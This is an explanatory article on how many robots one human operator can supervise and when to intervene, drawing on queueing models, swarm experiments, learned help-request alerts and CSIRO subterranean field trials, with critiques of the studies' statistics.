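In the chemical-plant simulation, the operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes. To be busy for less than 70% of that time, the operator would have had to average under about 3.3 seconds per input, including the time needed to understand the situation.

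### When all the robots ask at once

If all ten robots need help at the same moment and the operator spends a minute on each, the last one waits nine minutes. The average wait is four and a half minutes.

Robots in a team often share a radio relay, a map and a planner. If the relay fails, all ten robots may need help at once, however reliable each one is. The queueing model makes this look almost impossible because it assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others. Under that assumption, all ten would be stopped at once for only about two seconds in an eight-hour shift.

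One relay failure in an eight-hour shift adds ten minutes of work, which raises the operator's average workload by about two percentage points. A planner who looked only at that average would see little reason to reduce the team or bring in a second operator. To find out whether one operator is enough, it is more useful to ask which single faults could stop several robots, how long the last robot would then wait, and whether it could wait that long safely.

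A ground robot can often stand still for nine minutes, but a drone may run out of battery. Cummings and Mitchell note that most robots can follow a preprogrammed contingency plan if nobody attends to them. Team MARBLE's robots, for example, had a rule that sent them back towards radio range when they lost contact, without an operator telling them to return.

One burst of requests doesn't necessarily cause another, because the operator restarts the robots a minute apart and their next requests tend to be spread out too. But if the relay fails again, the burst will recur, so the operator may do better to repair the relay first, even though all ten robots then wait a little longer.

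### Searching with 4, 8 and 12 robots

*Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, by Lewis and Sycara, describes the best-known laboratory test of team size, which used simulated wheeled robots in a maze-like building from a 2006 rescue competition. Forty-five paid participants were divided into three groups of 15, and each participant worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

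The first group did the full task. They set waypoints for the robots, watched the cameras and marked each victim on a map. The second group only explored, trying to cover as much of the building as possible. The third only searched for victims, using the cameras of robots that followed routes recorded from the second group. Comparing the groups could show which part of the work limited the number of robots one person could supervise.

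In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), performance on the full task improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to 12. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. Eight was the best of the three sizes tested, but the peak could be anywhere between four and 12.

In the queueing model, an extra robot adds little but never makes the team worse, so the model does not predict the decline at 12 robots. It assumes that a request takes the same time regardless of team size, whereas Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows. The operator has to choose which robot to help, recall or work out its situation, plan what it should do, and translate that plan into commands. With 12 robots, the operator has more candidates to compare and has had more time to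 forget what each one was doing.

Performance can also level off for reasons unrelated to the operator. Olsen and Goodrich point out that extra robots don't help when there are too few targets and get in each other's way when space is tight. A lack of victims can't explain the result here, because Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) report in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that with 12 robots, participants doing the full task found only half as many victims as those who only searched.

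Participants doing the full task explored about as much of the building as those who only explored. Wang, Hsu and colleagues conclude that navigation was the limiting factor and the best candidate for automation. Participants could also have put navigation first and searched for victims with whatever attention was left. Either way, automating navigation should free attention for finding victims. The two papers and Lewis and Sycara's account appear to describe the same experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

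A follow-up tested automated navigation with 120 participants working in pairs. Each pair had 24 robots, which they either split into two sets of 12 or shared, and they either set waypoints by hand or let a path planner choose the routes. According to Lewis and Sycara, pairs with the path planner found more victims and marked them more accurately, although their robots didn't cover significantly more ground.

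To mark accurately, the operator must combine the robot's position, its heading and the direction of its camera, so better accuracy suggests better situation awareness. But the timing data suggested that operators were slightly less aware of where the robots were and which way they faced. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and Chien, 2011) likewise reports better performance with automated paths and possibly weaker awareness. An operator who no longer steers the robots may need a moment to work out where one is before marking what it has found.

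Another way to support larger teams is to let the operator search the robots' images at any time. With live video, a participant watching robot 3 can miss a victim who appears on robot 7's camera. Researchers had the robots take panoramic pictures at chosen points, which participants could search later. In a first test with four robots, participants with live video found more victims than those with panoramas when the count included marks up to 1.5 or 2 metres from the true position.

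*Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared panoramas with live video for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. Both groups found victims equally well, but the group with live video still marked them more accurately, perhaps because they could drive closer to the victims and judge their positions better. Panoramas were expected to help more as teams grew, because operators can look at stored images at any time, but this advantage didn't appear with up to 12 robots.

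These limits apply to people who direct each robot through waypoints and cameras. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground robots, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. Because the range is so wide, a number like "eight robots" is hard to interpret without a description of the task and the controls.

### How often to ask for a new plan

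Requests can also come from the planner. If the planner produces a new plan every 30 seconds and each takes 20 seconds to review, reviewing plans takes up two thirds of the operator's time before any robot needs help.

One display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment caused a similar problem. To prevent overload, it highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes to spread out the work. But a change that removed one conflict sometimes created another, which gave participants more work. Participants with this display became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed help. In the harder session, they had significantly longer queues than participants with the most automated display.

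In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Cummings, Clare and Hart had people supervise a simulated network of different kinds of vehicles, with software that prompted them to consider a new plan at three different rates. Rapid replanning raised workload and could make the whole system perform worse. People who ignored the prompts and replanned more often on their own did poorly, while people with video-game experience tended to work with the prompts and did better.

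How often a planner should prompt the operator depends on how quickly the situation changes and how long a plan takes to review, so the results don't give one ideal interval for every team. Instead of prompting at fixed times, a planner could wait until a new plan is clearly better than the current one. It would still need to alert the operator immediately if the current plan became unsafe.

The number of robots a person can supervise also varies between people. *Human–Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control* (Chen and Barnes, 2014), a review of the research, identifies spatial ability, control of attention and gaming experience as factors that may affect how well someone supervises robots. A robot team of a size that suits young pilots might overload other operators.

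### Commanding the robots as a group

The fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs its own share of the operator's attention, which isn't true when one command directs a whole group. If a command takes five minutes to write and keeps a group of ten robots busy for ten minutes, the operator can supervise three groups, or 30 robots. With groups of 100, the same arithmetic gives 300 robots.

Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, model the effort of commanding several robots by multiplying the interaction time for one robot by a function $f(N)$ of the number of robots involved, $N$. If the operator handles them one by one, $f(N)=N$. If one command reaches all of them, $f(N)$ can stay close to 1. The function accounts for the effort of giving commands, but the operator still has to see what the robots are doing and decide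 when a command is needed.

Watching robots can get harder even when the controls stay the same. In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 participants tried to keep small wheeled robots inside a taped area of 2.2 by 1.6 metres. Fifteen robots were always on the floor, and between one and 15 of them were moving. The only control was a button that made all the moving robots turn.

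Participants generally rated the task as harder and felt more aroused (alert or tense) when more robots were moving. Pressing the button took the same effort whether it turned one robot or 15, so the effort of giving a command can't explain these ratings. With more robots, at least one is more likely to be near the edge, and turning it back could send another out. Five-minute trials also felt harder than shorter ones.

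Kaduk and colleagues did not report how many robots left the area, so their results show that the work felt harder but not how many robots it took before people began to do it badly. Participants also reported more "flow", or absorption in the task, with several robots than with one, so some of the added demand may have been welcome.

Two papers examine what an operator needs to know when supervising a larger simulated swarm. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 participants helped 20 robots find a target on a map with hazards. The robots shared information and moved towards the target by themselves. Participants marked dangerous areas on a tablet and could swipe to push all the robots near their finger in one direction.

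The researchers paused each five-minute task twice to ask situation-awareness questions, as in Endsley's method. In the second round of tasks, participants who answered more questions correctly tended to get the robots closer to the target. The correlation between awareness score and remaining distance was −0.61, where −1 would be perfect. Knowing where things were and predicting what would happen next correlated more strongly with performance than understanding the current situation did. These correlations don't prove that awareness caused the better results, since a capable participant might do well on both.

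Practice had mixed effects. The median distance to the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres when hazards appeared in scattered places, but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres when hazards moved. The change for spreading hazards was not statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless reports that performance improved across attempts and that the interface was learnable. The paper says that people with higher measured awareness felt more aware, but the reported correlation is −0.51, which would mean the opposite.

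The companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), reports that more than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks, and more than half stayed in operation in nearly 94%. Since the robots could find targets by themselves, these figures don't show how much the participants contributed. Every task used 20 robots, so neither paper tests whether the interface would work as well with 100.

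### What group control hides

An operator who commands a group can lose track of individual robots. The tablet in the swarm study had no command for selecting one robot, because robots close together are hard to tap separately. It marked trapped and disabled robots in colour, so participants could see that something was wrong, but a swipe to free a trapped robot also pushed the working robots around it.

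Summary figures can hide the loss of many robots. The main performance measure in the study was the distance from the target to the average position of the robots still working. Suppose ten robots are at the target and ten are together 20 metres away, so that their average position is 10 metres from the target. If a hazard disables the ten distant robots, the distance falls to zero, which is a perfect score, even though half the team is lost. Wattearachchi and colleagues report losses separately in the companion paper, and an operator's display would have to do the same.

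The average can also hide a single robot in trouble. If 19 robots are at the target and one is 40 metres away, the average is only 2 metres off. In a search by cheap, interchangeable robots, the average may be all the operator needs. But if the stray robot carries the only medical kit or is blocking an exit, the operator needs to see it and command it separately.

A practical display could show the group as a whole and flag the robots that need individual help. The per-robot formula would then still apply, but only to that help. If 100 robots follow one command and each needs a minute of individual help about once every three hours, that help alone takes up more than half of the operator's time. Whether one person can manage such a team depends on how rarely robots need help and how reliably the display identifies the ones that do.

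### Sharing scarce help across a fleet

When several robots need help, the operator or the software has to decide which one gets it first. Olsen and Goodrich compare three methods. Software can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort from the operator but leaves urgent cases waiting. The operator can choose from a display of all the robots, which takes longer as the team grows. Software can also rank the robots by how much attention they seem to need.

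Ranking robots by need works only if the measure of need is good, and the robot in the worst condition isn't always the one that would benefit most from a minute of help. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. Software that ranks robots by lack of progress would keep putting it first, although the operator might do best to abandon it.

Fleet learning is another reason to choose carefully which robots to help, because robots can learn from the help they receive. Hoque and colleagues formalised the problem in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), with many robots sharing a smaller number of people. Software ranks the robots by priority and assigns available people to those at the top. Priority can depend on whether a robot has broken a constraint, how uncertain it is about its next action, and how likely it is to fail. The system records a person's actions while they control a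 robot, and the whole fleet later trains on them.

A minute of help can therefore be useful long after it ends. If training lets the ten robots in the earlier example run for 20 minutes between requests instead of ten, fan-out rises from 11 to 21. If routine problems can wait, the supervisor may do better to help a robot in an unfamiliar situation first, because the fleet can learn more from that situation.

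Hoque and colleagues measure the benefit as return on human effort. This is roughly the fleet's reward, a score for doing the task well, divided by the amount of human help it uses, with an adjustment for the numbers of robots and people. They add one to the amount of help to avoid dividing by zero when a fleet needs none.

In simulations with 100 robots, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives tested. The simulated supervisors were computer programs that could already do the tasks. They did not get tired or need time to understand a robot's situation, which is a large part of a real operator's work. A physical test used four robot arms and two people, too few to show how one person would cope with a large fleet.

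The ratio can also favor a fleet that asks for too little help. Suppose one fleet completes 90 jobs with 30 minutes of help, while another completes 100 jobs with 100 minutes. The first completes three jobs per minute of help and the second only one. The first fleet may be the better choice for sorting parcels, but if each job is a rescue, saving ten more people is easily worth another 70 minutes of an operator's time. The ratio also leaves out how long each robot waited, so a fleet can score well even if one robot waits nine minutes for help it needed immediately.

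## When an intervention helps and when it harms

An intervention is worth making if it adds more to the robots' expected progress than it costs in the operator's attention. As a formula, the operator should step in when

$$E[P_{\text{help}}] - E[P_{\text{alone}}] > C$$

where $P$ is progress over some period after the decision and $C$ is the cost of the attention and the interruption, in the same units as progress.

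Hussein and colleagues describe a robot's performance with two functions, one for when a person is interacting with it and one for when it works alone. Both depend on how autonomous the robot is and how complicated its situation is. A highly autonomous robot's performance drops little when the operator ignores it, but it also improves less with help.

Suppose a robot has stopped at a pile of debris. If it finds a way round, it will explore 20 square metres in the next minute. Without help it has a 60% chance of finding one, so the expected area is 12 square metres. A good waypoint raises the chance to 90% and the expected area to 18 square metres, a gain of six. Placing the waypoint takes 15 seconds, and Hussein and colleagues cite evidence that people can need up to 7 seconds to get back into a task after an interruption. If the operator's attention would add 0.2 square metres per second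 elsewhere, those 22 seconds would lose at most 4.4 square metres, which is less than the waypoint gains.

If the operator is less skilled and the waypoints work only 75% of the time, helping gains three square metres but still loses 4.4, so the operator should leave the robot alone. This is easy to miss because three in four interventions would appear to succeed, and nobody sees what the robot would have done by itself.

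The operator can also wait before deciding whether to intervene. Waiting gives the robot a chance to recover, and with some robot teams, delaying even a correct command improves the result.

### Commands that arrive too early

A swarm whose robots coordinate by copying their neighbours can do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after each command. This is called neglect benevolence. The fan-out formula, by contrast, assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

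Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied neglect benevolence with 40 simulated robots in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. The operator broadcasts a compass heading, but each robot misreads it because its own sense of direction is off. The errors have a standard deviation of roughly 70 or 80 degrees, depending on how one reads the paper's notation. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and those of its neighbours within 4 metres. This gradually cancels out the errors, and connected robots end up moving the same way.

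In a simple example, three robots are in a row. The middle one can sense both of the others, but the outer two can't sense each other. The operator sends "go east". The middle robot heads east, but the outer two head 60 degrees off in opposite directions. Each time the outer robots average their headings with the middle robot's, their error halves. After four seconds, the operator sees the robots still spreading apart and sends the same command again. The robots misread it by the same amounts, so the outer two are again 60 degrees off.

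| Seconds since first command | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of outer robots, one command | 60° | 30° | 15° | 7.5° | 3.8° | 1.9° | 0.9° |
| Error of outer robots, repeated at 4 s | 60° | 30° | 60° | 30° | 15° | 7.5° | 3.8° |

The second command only delays the swarm by four seconds. An operator who repeated it every four seconds would never keep the error below 30 degrees for long. The robots would also keep drifting apart, and once they are more than 4 metres from each other, they can no longer correct their headings.

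Walker and colleagues had 21 people use such a swarm to look for 40 hidden targets in a 100-by-100-metre area. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the robots had to stay together. Participants could also switch on flocking rules, which pull distant neighbours closer and push very close ones apart. Each person worked under three conditions: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

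| Condition | Targets found | Commands sent | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

Participants with a delay sent fewer commands, and their swarms had higher connectivity, a score that is zero when the swarm has split and rises as its robots become more closely linked. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

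The experiment is good evidence that frequent commands break up this kind of swarm, but weaker evidence that waiting leads to better results, because participants without a delay sent the most commands and also found the most targets. Delay changes the time between commands, but it also means the operator sees old positions. A more direct test would give everyone an up-to-date display and vary only how long they had to wait before the next command.

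Participants who made frequent use of the flocking rules covered more ground than those who used them sparingly, but their swarms strayed further from the intended heading and fewer of their commands ended with the robots in agreement. The two groups found similar numbers of targets, and in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), Walker and colleagues call the strategies equally successful. With only 21 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

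### Finding the best moment

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. For a given system, command and measure of performance, such as the time to reach a goal, a state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, lists a proof that every stable linear system whose rules do not change over time has this property.

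Even a single robot on a straight track can show it. Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second is one tenth of its distance to the goal in metres, so it slows down as it approaches. It starts at 0 and is heading for a point 10 metres away when the operator decides that it should stop at 8 metres instead. Being within 10 centimetres is close enough. If the operator sends the new goal immediately, the time to arrive is

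$$t = 10\,\ln\frac{8}{0.1} \approx 44 \text{ seconds}$$

because the robot crawls over the last stretch. If the operator lets it continue towards the old goal, it reaches 7.9 metres after

$$t = 10\,\ln\frac{10}{10-7.9} \approx 16 \text{ seconds}$$

and the operator can send the new goal then. Waiting saves 28 seconds because the old goal happens to lie just beyond the new one. If the new goal were 8 metres in the opposite direction, every second of waiting would be wasted. The proof therefore doesn't mean that waiting is usually a good idea, only that such a system has some states in which it is. In this example, a controller that drove at full speed until it was close would remove most of the benefit.

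Sycara gives examples with more robots. In one, the goal changed, and when the operator's command took effect at once, the swarm split and only four robots reached the new goal. All of them reached it when the command came later. In another, robots were changing formation in a room. The best time for the command was 20.6 seconds after the start, and 10.0 seconds was too early.

An operator can't judge these times by eye, so Nagavalli and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the best moment to give a command. It has to predict how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each possible time, so it needs a good model of the swarm. Hussein and colleagues suggest a rougher estimate based on the time since the last intervention, how well the robots are keeping to their heading, and how close together they are.

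People can also get better at timing their interventions with practice. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked participants to switch a swarm from one shape to another and compared their timing with the computed optimum. Participants learned to approximate the optimum, and they performed better when displays showed how close the robots were to agreement.

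### Novices and experts in the same tunnels

Waiting can also help with a single robot, because one that looks stuck may free itself. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more experienced operators are better at judging when to wait. The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with some robotics background, and five experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels modelled on those of the DARPA competition and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint.

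Everyone watched the same recording of the robot's movements until they intervened, when the simulation stopped. Jiang and colleagues later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to measure how much the robot would have explored, and compared this with how much it would have explored if it had continued alone.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups and tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still or sitting close to a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot longer to recover by itself, and one admitted that if they had waited longer, it would probably have returned to the efficient route. The experienced operators also directed the robot away from problem areas, while in one tunnel other participants sent it into the narrow passage where it was going to get stuck.

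After a novice intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more or less area than it did alone ($p = 0.13$). In the third tunnel, the robot alone did better than the average participant in every group. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Many of the others had presumably used their one intervention earlier, while the robot was doing well.

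Jiang and colleagues suggest that experts did better because they waited longer before intervening. But the experts also placed better waypoints, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of placement. The simulator could be used to separate them by applying an expert's waypoint at the moment a novice intervened, and a novice's waypoint at the moment an expert intervened.

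### How far to trust the comparison

The statistics make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Each of the 27 people went through four tunnels, which gives 108 measurements. The timing analysis divides these into 12 combinations of group and tunnel and reports 96 residual degrees of freedom (108 minus 12), which is right only if all the measurements are independent. But someone who intervenes early in one tunnel will probably do so in the next. A comparison between the three groups should be based on the 27 people, which would leave 24 degrees of freedom (27 minus 3).

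The analysis of explored area includes the robot operating alone as a fourth group. The degrees of freedom are again 96, which is consistent with the robot contributing only one run per tunnel, or four values. With so few values, the test comparing novices with the robot alone was unlikely to detect a moderate difference, so the result of $p = 0.13$ doesn't show that novices' help was useless.

The statistics behind the claim that experts beat the robot seem inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ for that comparison but $p = 0.036$ for the overall difference among the four groups. A pairwise difference that strong should have made the overall test much more significant. The expert group also had just five members, all the experienced operators the researchers could find.

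Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators, although the novices' interventions led to less exploration. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2. The middle group may have been less confident because they were more aware of what could go wrong. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings, including seven novices. The printed averages and spreads give a test statistic of about 9, not the reported 23.29, though the difference between groups would still be significant.

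The study's design may explain part of the overconfidence. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant placed a waypoint, so nobody found out whether it had worked. A novice who watched the robot drive into a dead end would have had reason to lower their rating. Still, a real operator busy with several robots may not see the result of each intervention either, and could stay overconfident for a long time.

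### Teaching a robot when to ask

If novices step in too early and can't tell that their help is poor, it may be better to let the robot decide when it needs help. Robots usually do this by a fixed rule, such as sending an alert after standing still for 12 seconds. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rule with a neural network trained on records of earlier missions.

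The network receives a window of recent data, including the robot's speed, how much new area it has explored, the time since its last alert, and maps of the obstacles around it. It produces three outputs:

- a prediction, from 0 to 1, of how much progress the robot will make alone;
- a prediction, from 0 to 1, of how much progress will follow if a person intervenes;
- a value for each of the two available actions, continuing alone and asking for help.

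The robot takes the action with the higher value. The two predictions do not directly affect this choice, but training the network to make them forces it to learn information that also helps it estimate the value of each action.

The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with additional interventions generated by a model of how novices and experts place waypoints. Jiang and colleagues fitted that model to the 27 participants of the tunnel study. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it looked for the choices that lead to the highest total reward. Exploring new area earns 1 point per time step, and failing to do so costs 1. If the robot asks for help and the person's intervention leads to progress, the reward is

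$$r = 1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra area explored after the intervention. An unanswered alert costs 1 point if the robot then makes progress by itself and earns 1 if it stays stuck.

This reward differs from the value-of-intervention test in two ways. It counts the progress made after an intervention, not the difference the intervention made, so an alert can earn a high reward even if the robot was about to free itself. It also applies no penalty to a successful intervention, however busy the operator was. The reward hardly depends on how much progress was made. If $\Delta$ is in square metres, a gain of 0.1 earns 6.2 points, a gain of 5 earns 10.9 and a gain of 50 earns 11.0.

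The trained network asked for help selectively, not constantly as one might expect. It mostly sent alerts when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone, especially if it also predicted that a person could help. This is close to the result of applying the test, even though nobody programmed the comparison.

In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the network to a fixed rule, a simple rule based on the two predictions, and LinUCB, an established learning method that makes each decision without planning ahead.

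| Method | Area explored with expert-like help (m²) | With novice-like help (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| Rule based on predictions | 218.6 | 205.4 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 |
| Network trained without the predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Full network | 232.0 | 217.0 |

Simpler methods achieved most of the gain over the fixed rule. With expert-like help, the full network explored only 3% more than LinUCB, and without the two predictions it explored less.

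Jiang and colleagues directly measured the left side of the value-of-intervention test in another simulation. They picked 40 robot states at random and ran each twice from nearly the same starting conditions, once with an intervention and once with the robot continuing alone. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

This comparison is better evidence that help made a difference than a count of successful interventions, because it includes what would have happened without help. But the simulated helpers always answered immediately, and the comparison doesn't account for the attention that helping requires. Whether 7.7 square metres justifies interrupting an operator depends on what else the operator could have been doing.

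### Twenty people supervising a real Spot

Jiang and colleagues tested the network with 20 participants, who supervised a Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: without alerts, with alerts from a fixed rule, and with alerts from the network. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. Participants also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject each label, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

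| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to successful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rule and 19% more than without alerts. Both differences were significant, as was the drop in workload, but the differences in trust and recovery time were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher for the fixed rule because it reacts to things people can see, such as a stopped robot.

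Multiplying the number of alerts by the success rate gives about eight successful alerts per session with the fixed rule and seven with the network. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four. The network therefore mostly removed alerts that would have failed, and it may also have timed the rest better. However, an alert counted as successful only if progress followed before the next one, so sending fewer alerts gave each more time to succeed.

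Workload was highest when participants received no alerts, even though nothing interrupted them. They had to keep checking the robot themselves, and several said that alerts were most useful while they were busy with the pictures. The cost $C$ in the test should therefore include the effort of watching for trouble, which a reliable alert can save. Jiang and colleagues do not list accuracy in checking the pictures among their measures, so the results would not show whether participants explored more by checking the pictures less accurately.

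Most participants were novices, and all the sessions used one robot and one kind of task. The physical study shows that these learned alerts worked better than one fixed rule. Because it left out LinUCB, which performed nearly as well as the network in simulation, it doesn't establish that a robot needs a network this elaborate.

### Who should start the request

In the tunnel study, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help a robot that asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to initiate the request. None had worked with a robot that asked for help when they answered, but the lower workload in the Spot study suggests that their preference was sound. Jiang and colleagues report that novices had the strongest preference for robot requests and experienced operators were more willing to step in unprompted, but expertise had no statistically significant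 effect on the answers.

Hussein and colleagues describe the weaknesses of letting the operator decide when to intervene. An overloaded operator may decide too late, and one who has long watched a robot work reliably becomes less likely to notice when it fails. A robot that asks for help avoids both problems, provided it can detect that something is wrong. A rule based on explored area would probably not have raised an alert for the Team MARBLE robot that mapped a false corridor after its fall. The network might also have missed the problem, since it too relies on the robot's own record of explored area.

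Operators who get used to alerts may also check the robots less between alerts. The Spot study's ten-minute sessions were too short to show whether this happens. Researchers could test this by switching the alerts off without warning after several hours and measuring how long operators take to notice a stuck robot.

Robots can get help from sources other than the operator. *VADER* (2024) describes a system that lets a robot ask either a person or another robot. Software checks camera images for errors by answering questions about them, and a language model decides when to ask for help and whom to ask. In a pilot study, one robot got help from another to clear a table. In a study with 19 people, a robot asked a person to clear its path, and participants compared it with a robot that didn't ask. Asking another robot saves the operator's attention but takes up that robot's time. Some problems,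 such as deciding whether a label is right, may still need a person.

Contacting the operator can also take up other robots' time. In *FlyKites* (2025), which deals with exploration under limited communication, a request counts as answered only if a chain of robots connects the robot in trouble to the operator until the help is finished. A chain of three robots held for two minutes uses six minutes of robot time, in addition to the operator's attention. A request may therefore be worthwhile near the base but not deep in a tunnel.

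### When several robots compete for help

Both studies by Jiang and colleagues used one robot, so neither tested what happens when several robots need the operator's attention at once. The alert rate in the Spot study would be a problem in a larger team. At 10.7 alerts per robot in ten minutes, ten robots would produce one alert every 5.6 seconds, and each recovery took 11 seconds on average. If recovery occupies the operator fully, one robot would take up about a fifth of the session and five would take up nearly all of it, leaving almost no time to check pictures.

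When several robots need the same operator, helping one makes the others wait. In the value-of-intervention test, this delay counts against intervening, so the threshold for asking for help should rise when the operator is busy. The network can't adjust for the operator's workload because its inputs cover only one robot and its surroundings. Jiang and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work.

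*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) summarises several theoretical approaches to the allocation problem, including one by Costen and colleagues in which robots bid for shared help. Their method weighs the immediate benefit of a request against what it would reveal about the operator's skill at helping. This would be useful with overconfident novices, whose ratings of their own skill are a poor guide. In the paper's own model, an agent can keep looking for an answer after asking, and no longer needs help if it finds one. A stuck robot could likewise keep searching for a way out while it waits.

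Sycara describes two experiments in which people had to choose between robots. Participants searched for victims through the robots' cameras while also fixing robots that failed. In the first experiment, all failures took equally long to fix. One group had an alarm panel that showed every failed robot, another had a queue that sent them to one failed robot at a time, and a third had no aid. Both aids helped, but the panel helped more. The order of repairs shouldn't have mattered, so the panel's advantage may have come from letting participants pick a robot that fitted in with what they were already doing.

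In the second experiment, some failures took longer to fix than others. People with a queue that put the quickest repairs first got robots working again about as well as people with the alarm panel, even though those with the panel did not follow that order. People with a queue missed fewer victims and reported less mental workload than people with the panel, who had to decide each time which robot to help.

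## Field trials with real robot teams

Most of the evidence on when to intervene comes from simulations or studies of a single robot. Testing whether an operator helps a whole team in the field requires running the same robots on the same mission with and without intervention. Robinson and colleagues did this with the robots and software that Team CSIRO Data61 built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge.

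### Four runs in a cave

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge had separate events for tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves, followed by a final in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021. In the deciding run, DARPA hid 40 objects and allowed each team only 45 reports, so a team that found every object could make at most five false reports. CSIRO Data61 tied for the highest score but came second on the tie-break, which was the time of the last detection.

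DARPA had cancelled the cave event because of COVID-19, so the team staged its own in natural caves at Chillagoe, in Queensland. Robinson and colleagues examined the logs of four one-hour runs. The robots travelled 2,425 metres, and the team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects, four in each run. The robots had detected 14 of these, and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map. The operator took control during only four periods, each time to send robots into new areas, which led to two more detections.

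All four runs got the same score, including the one in which the robots were active for the least time and travelled the shortest distance. Nobody ran the robots in the caves without an operator, so the logs can't show what the operator added. But the operator did so little that it seemed the robots might manage alone, and Robinson and colleagues designed an experiment to test this.

### Twelve missions on three courses

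Over three days at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, two operators each ran two half-hour missions a day. In one mission, the operator could intervene freely. In the other, he launched the robots and confirmed what they found but could not direct them, even if a robot was stuck or heading for ground he knew it couldn't cross. Each day, staff moved fences, barriers and barrels to make a new course with 16 objects. Most missions used three robots, but Missions 3 and 4 used four.

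| Missions | Course | Found with intervention | Found without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the total without intervention as 81. That figure appears to include two objects that the team reported just after Mission 8 ended, although according to the paper those objects didn't count.

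Intervention therefore gained 11 objects, seven of them in Missions 5 and 6. Three of the six pairs were tied, and the teams with intervention won the other three. That is weak evidence of a general advantage, because even if intervention made no difference, one side would win all three untied pairs one time in four.

The paper calculates percentage gains in a slightly unusual way, dividing each difference by the average of the two conditions. Dividing by the result for missions without intervention is easier to interpret and gives slightly higher percentages.

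| | With intervention | Without | Gain in the paper | Gain over no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, as published | 90 | 81 | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Ground covered (m²) | 17,714 | 15,937 | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Distance travelled (m) | 9,455 | 8,324 | 12.7% | 13.6% |

With 79 objects instead of 81, the first gain would be 13.9%.

### The passage that stopped a team

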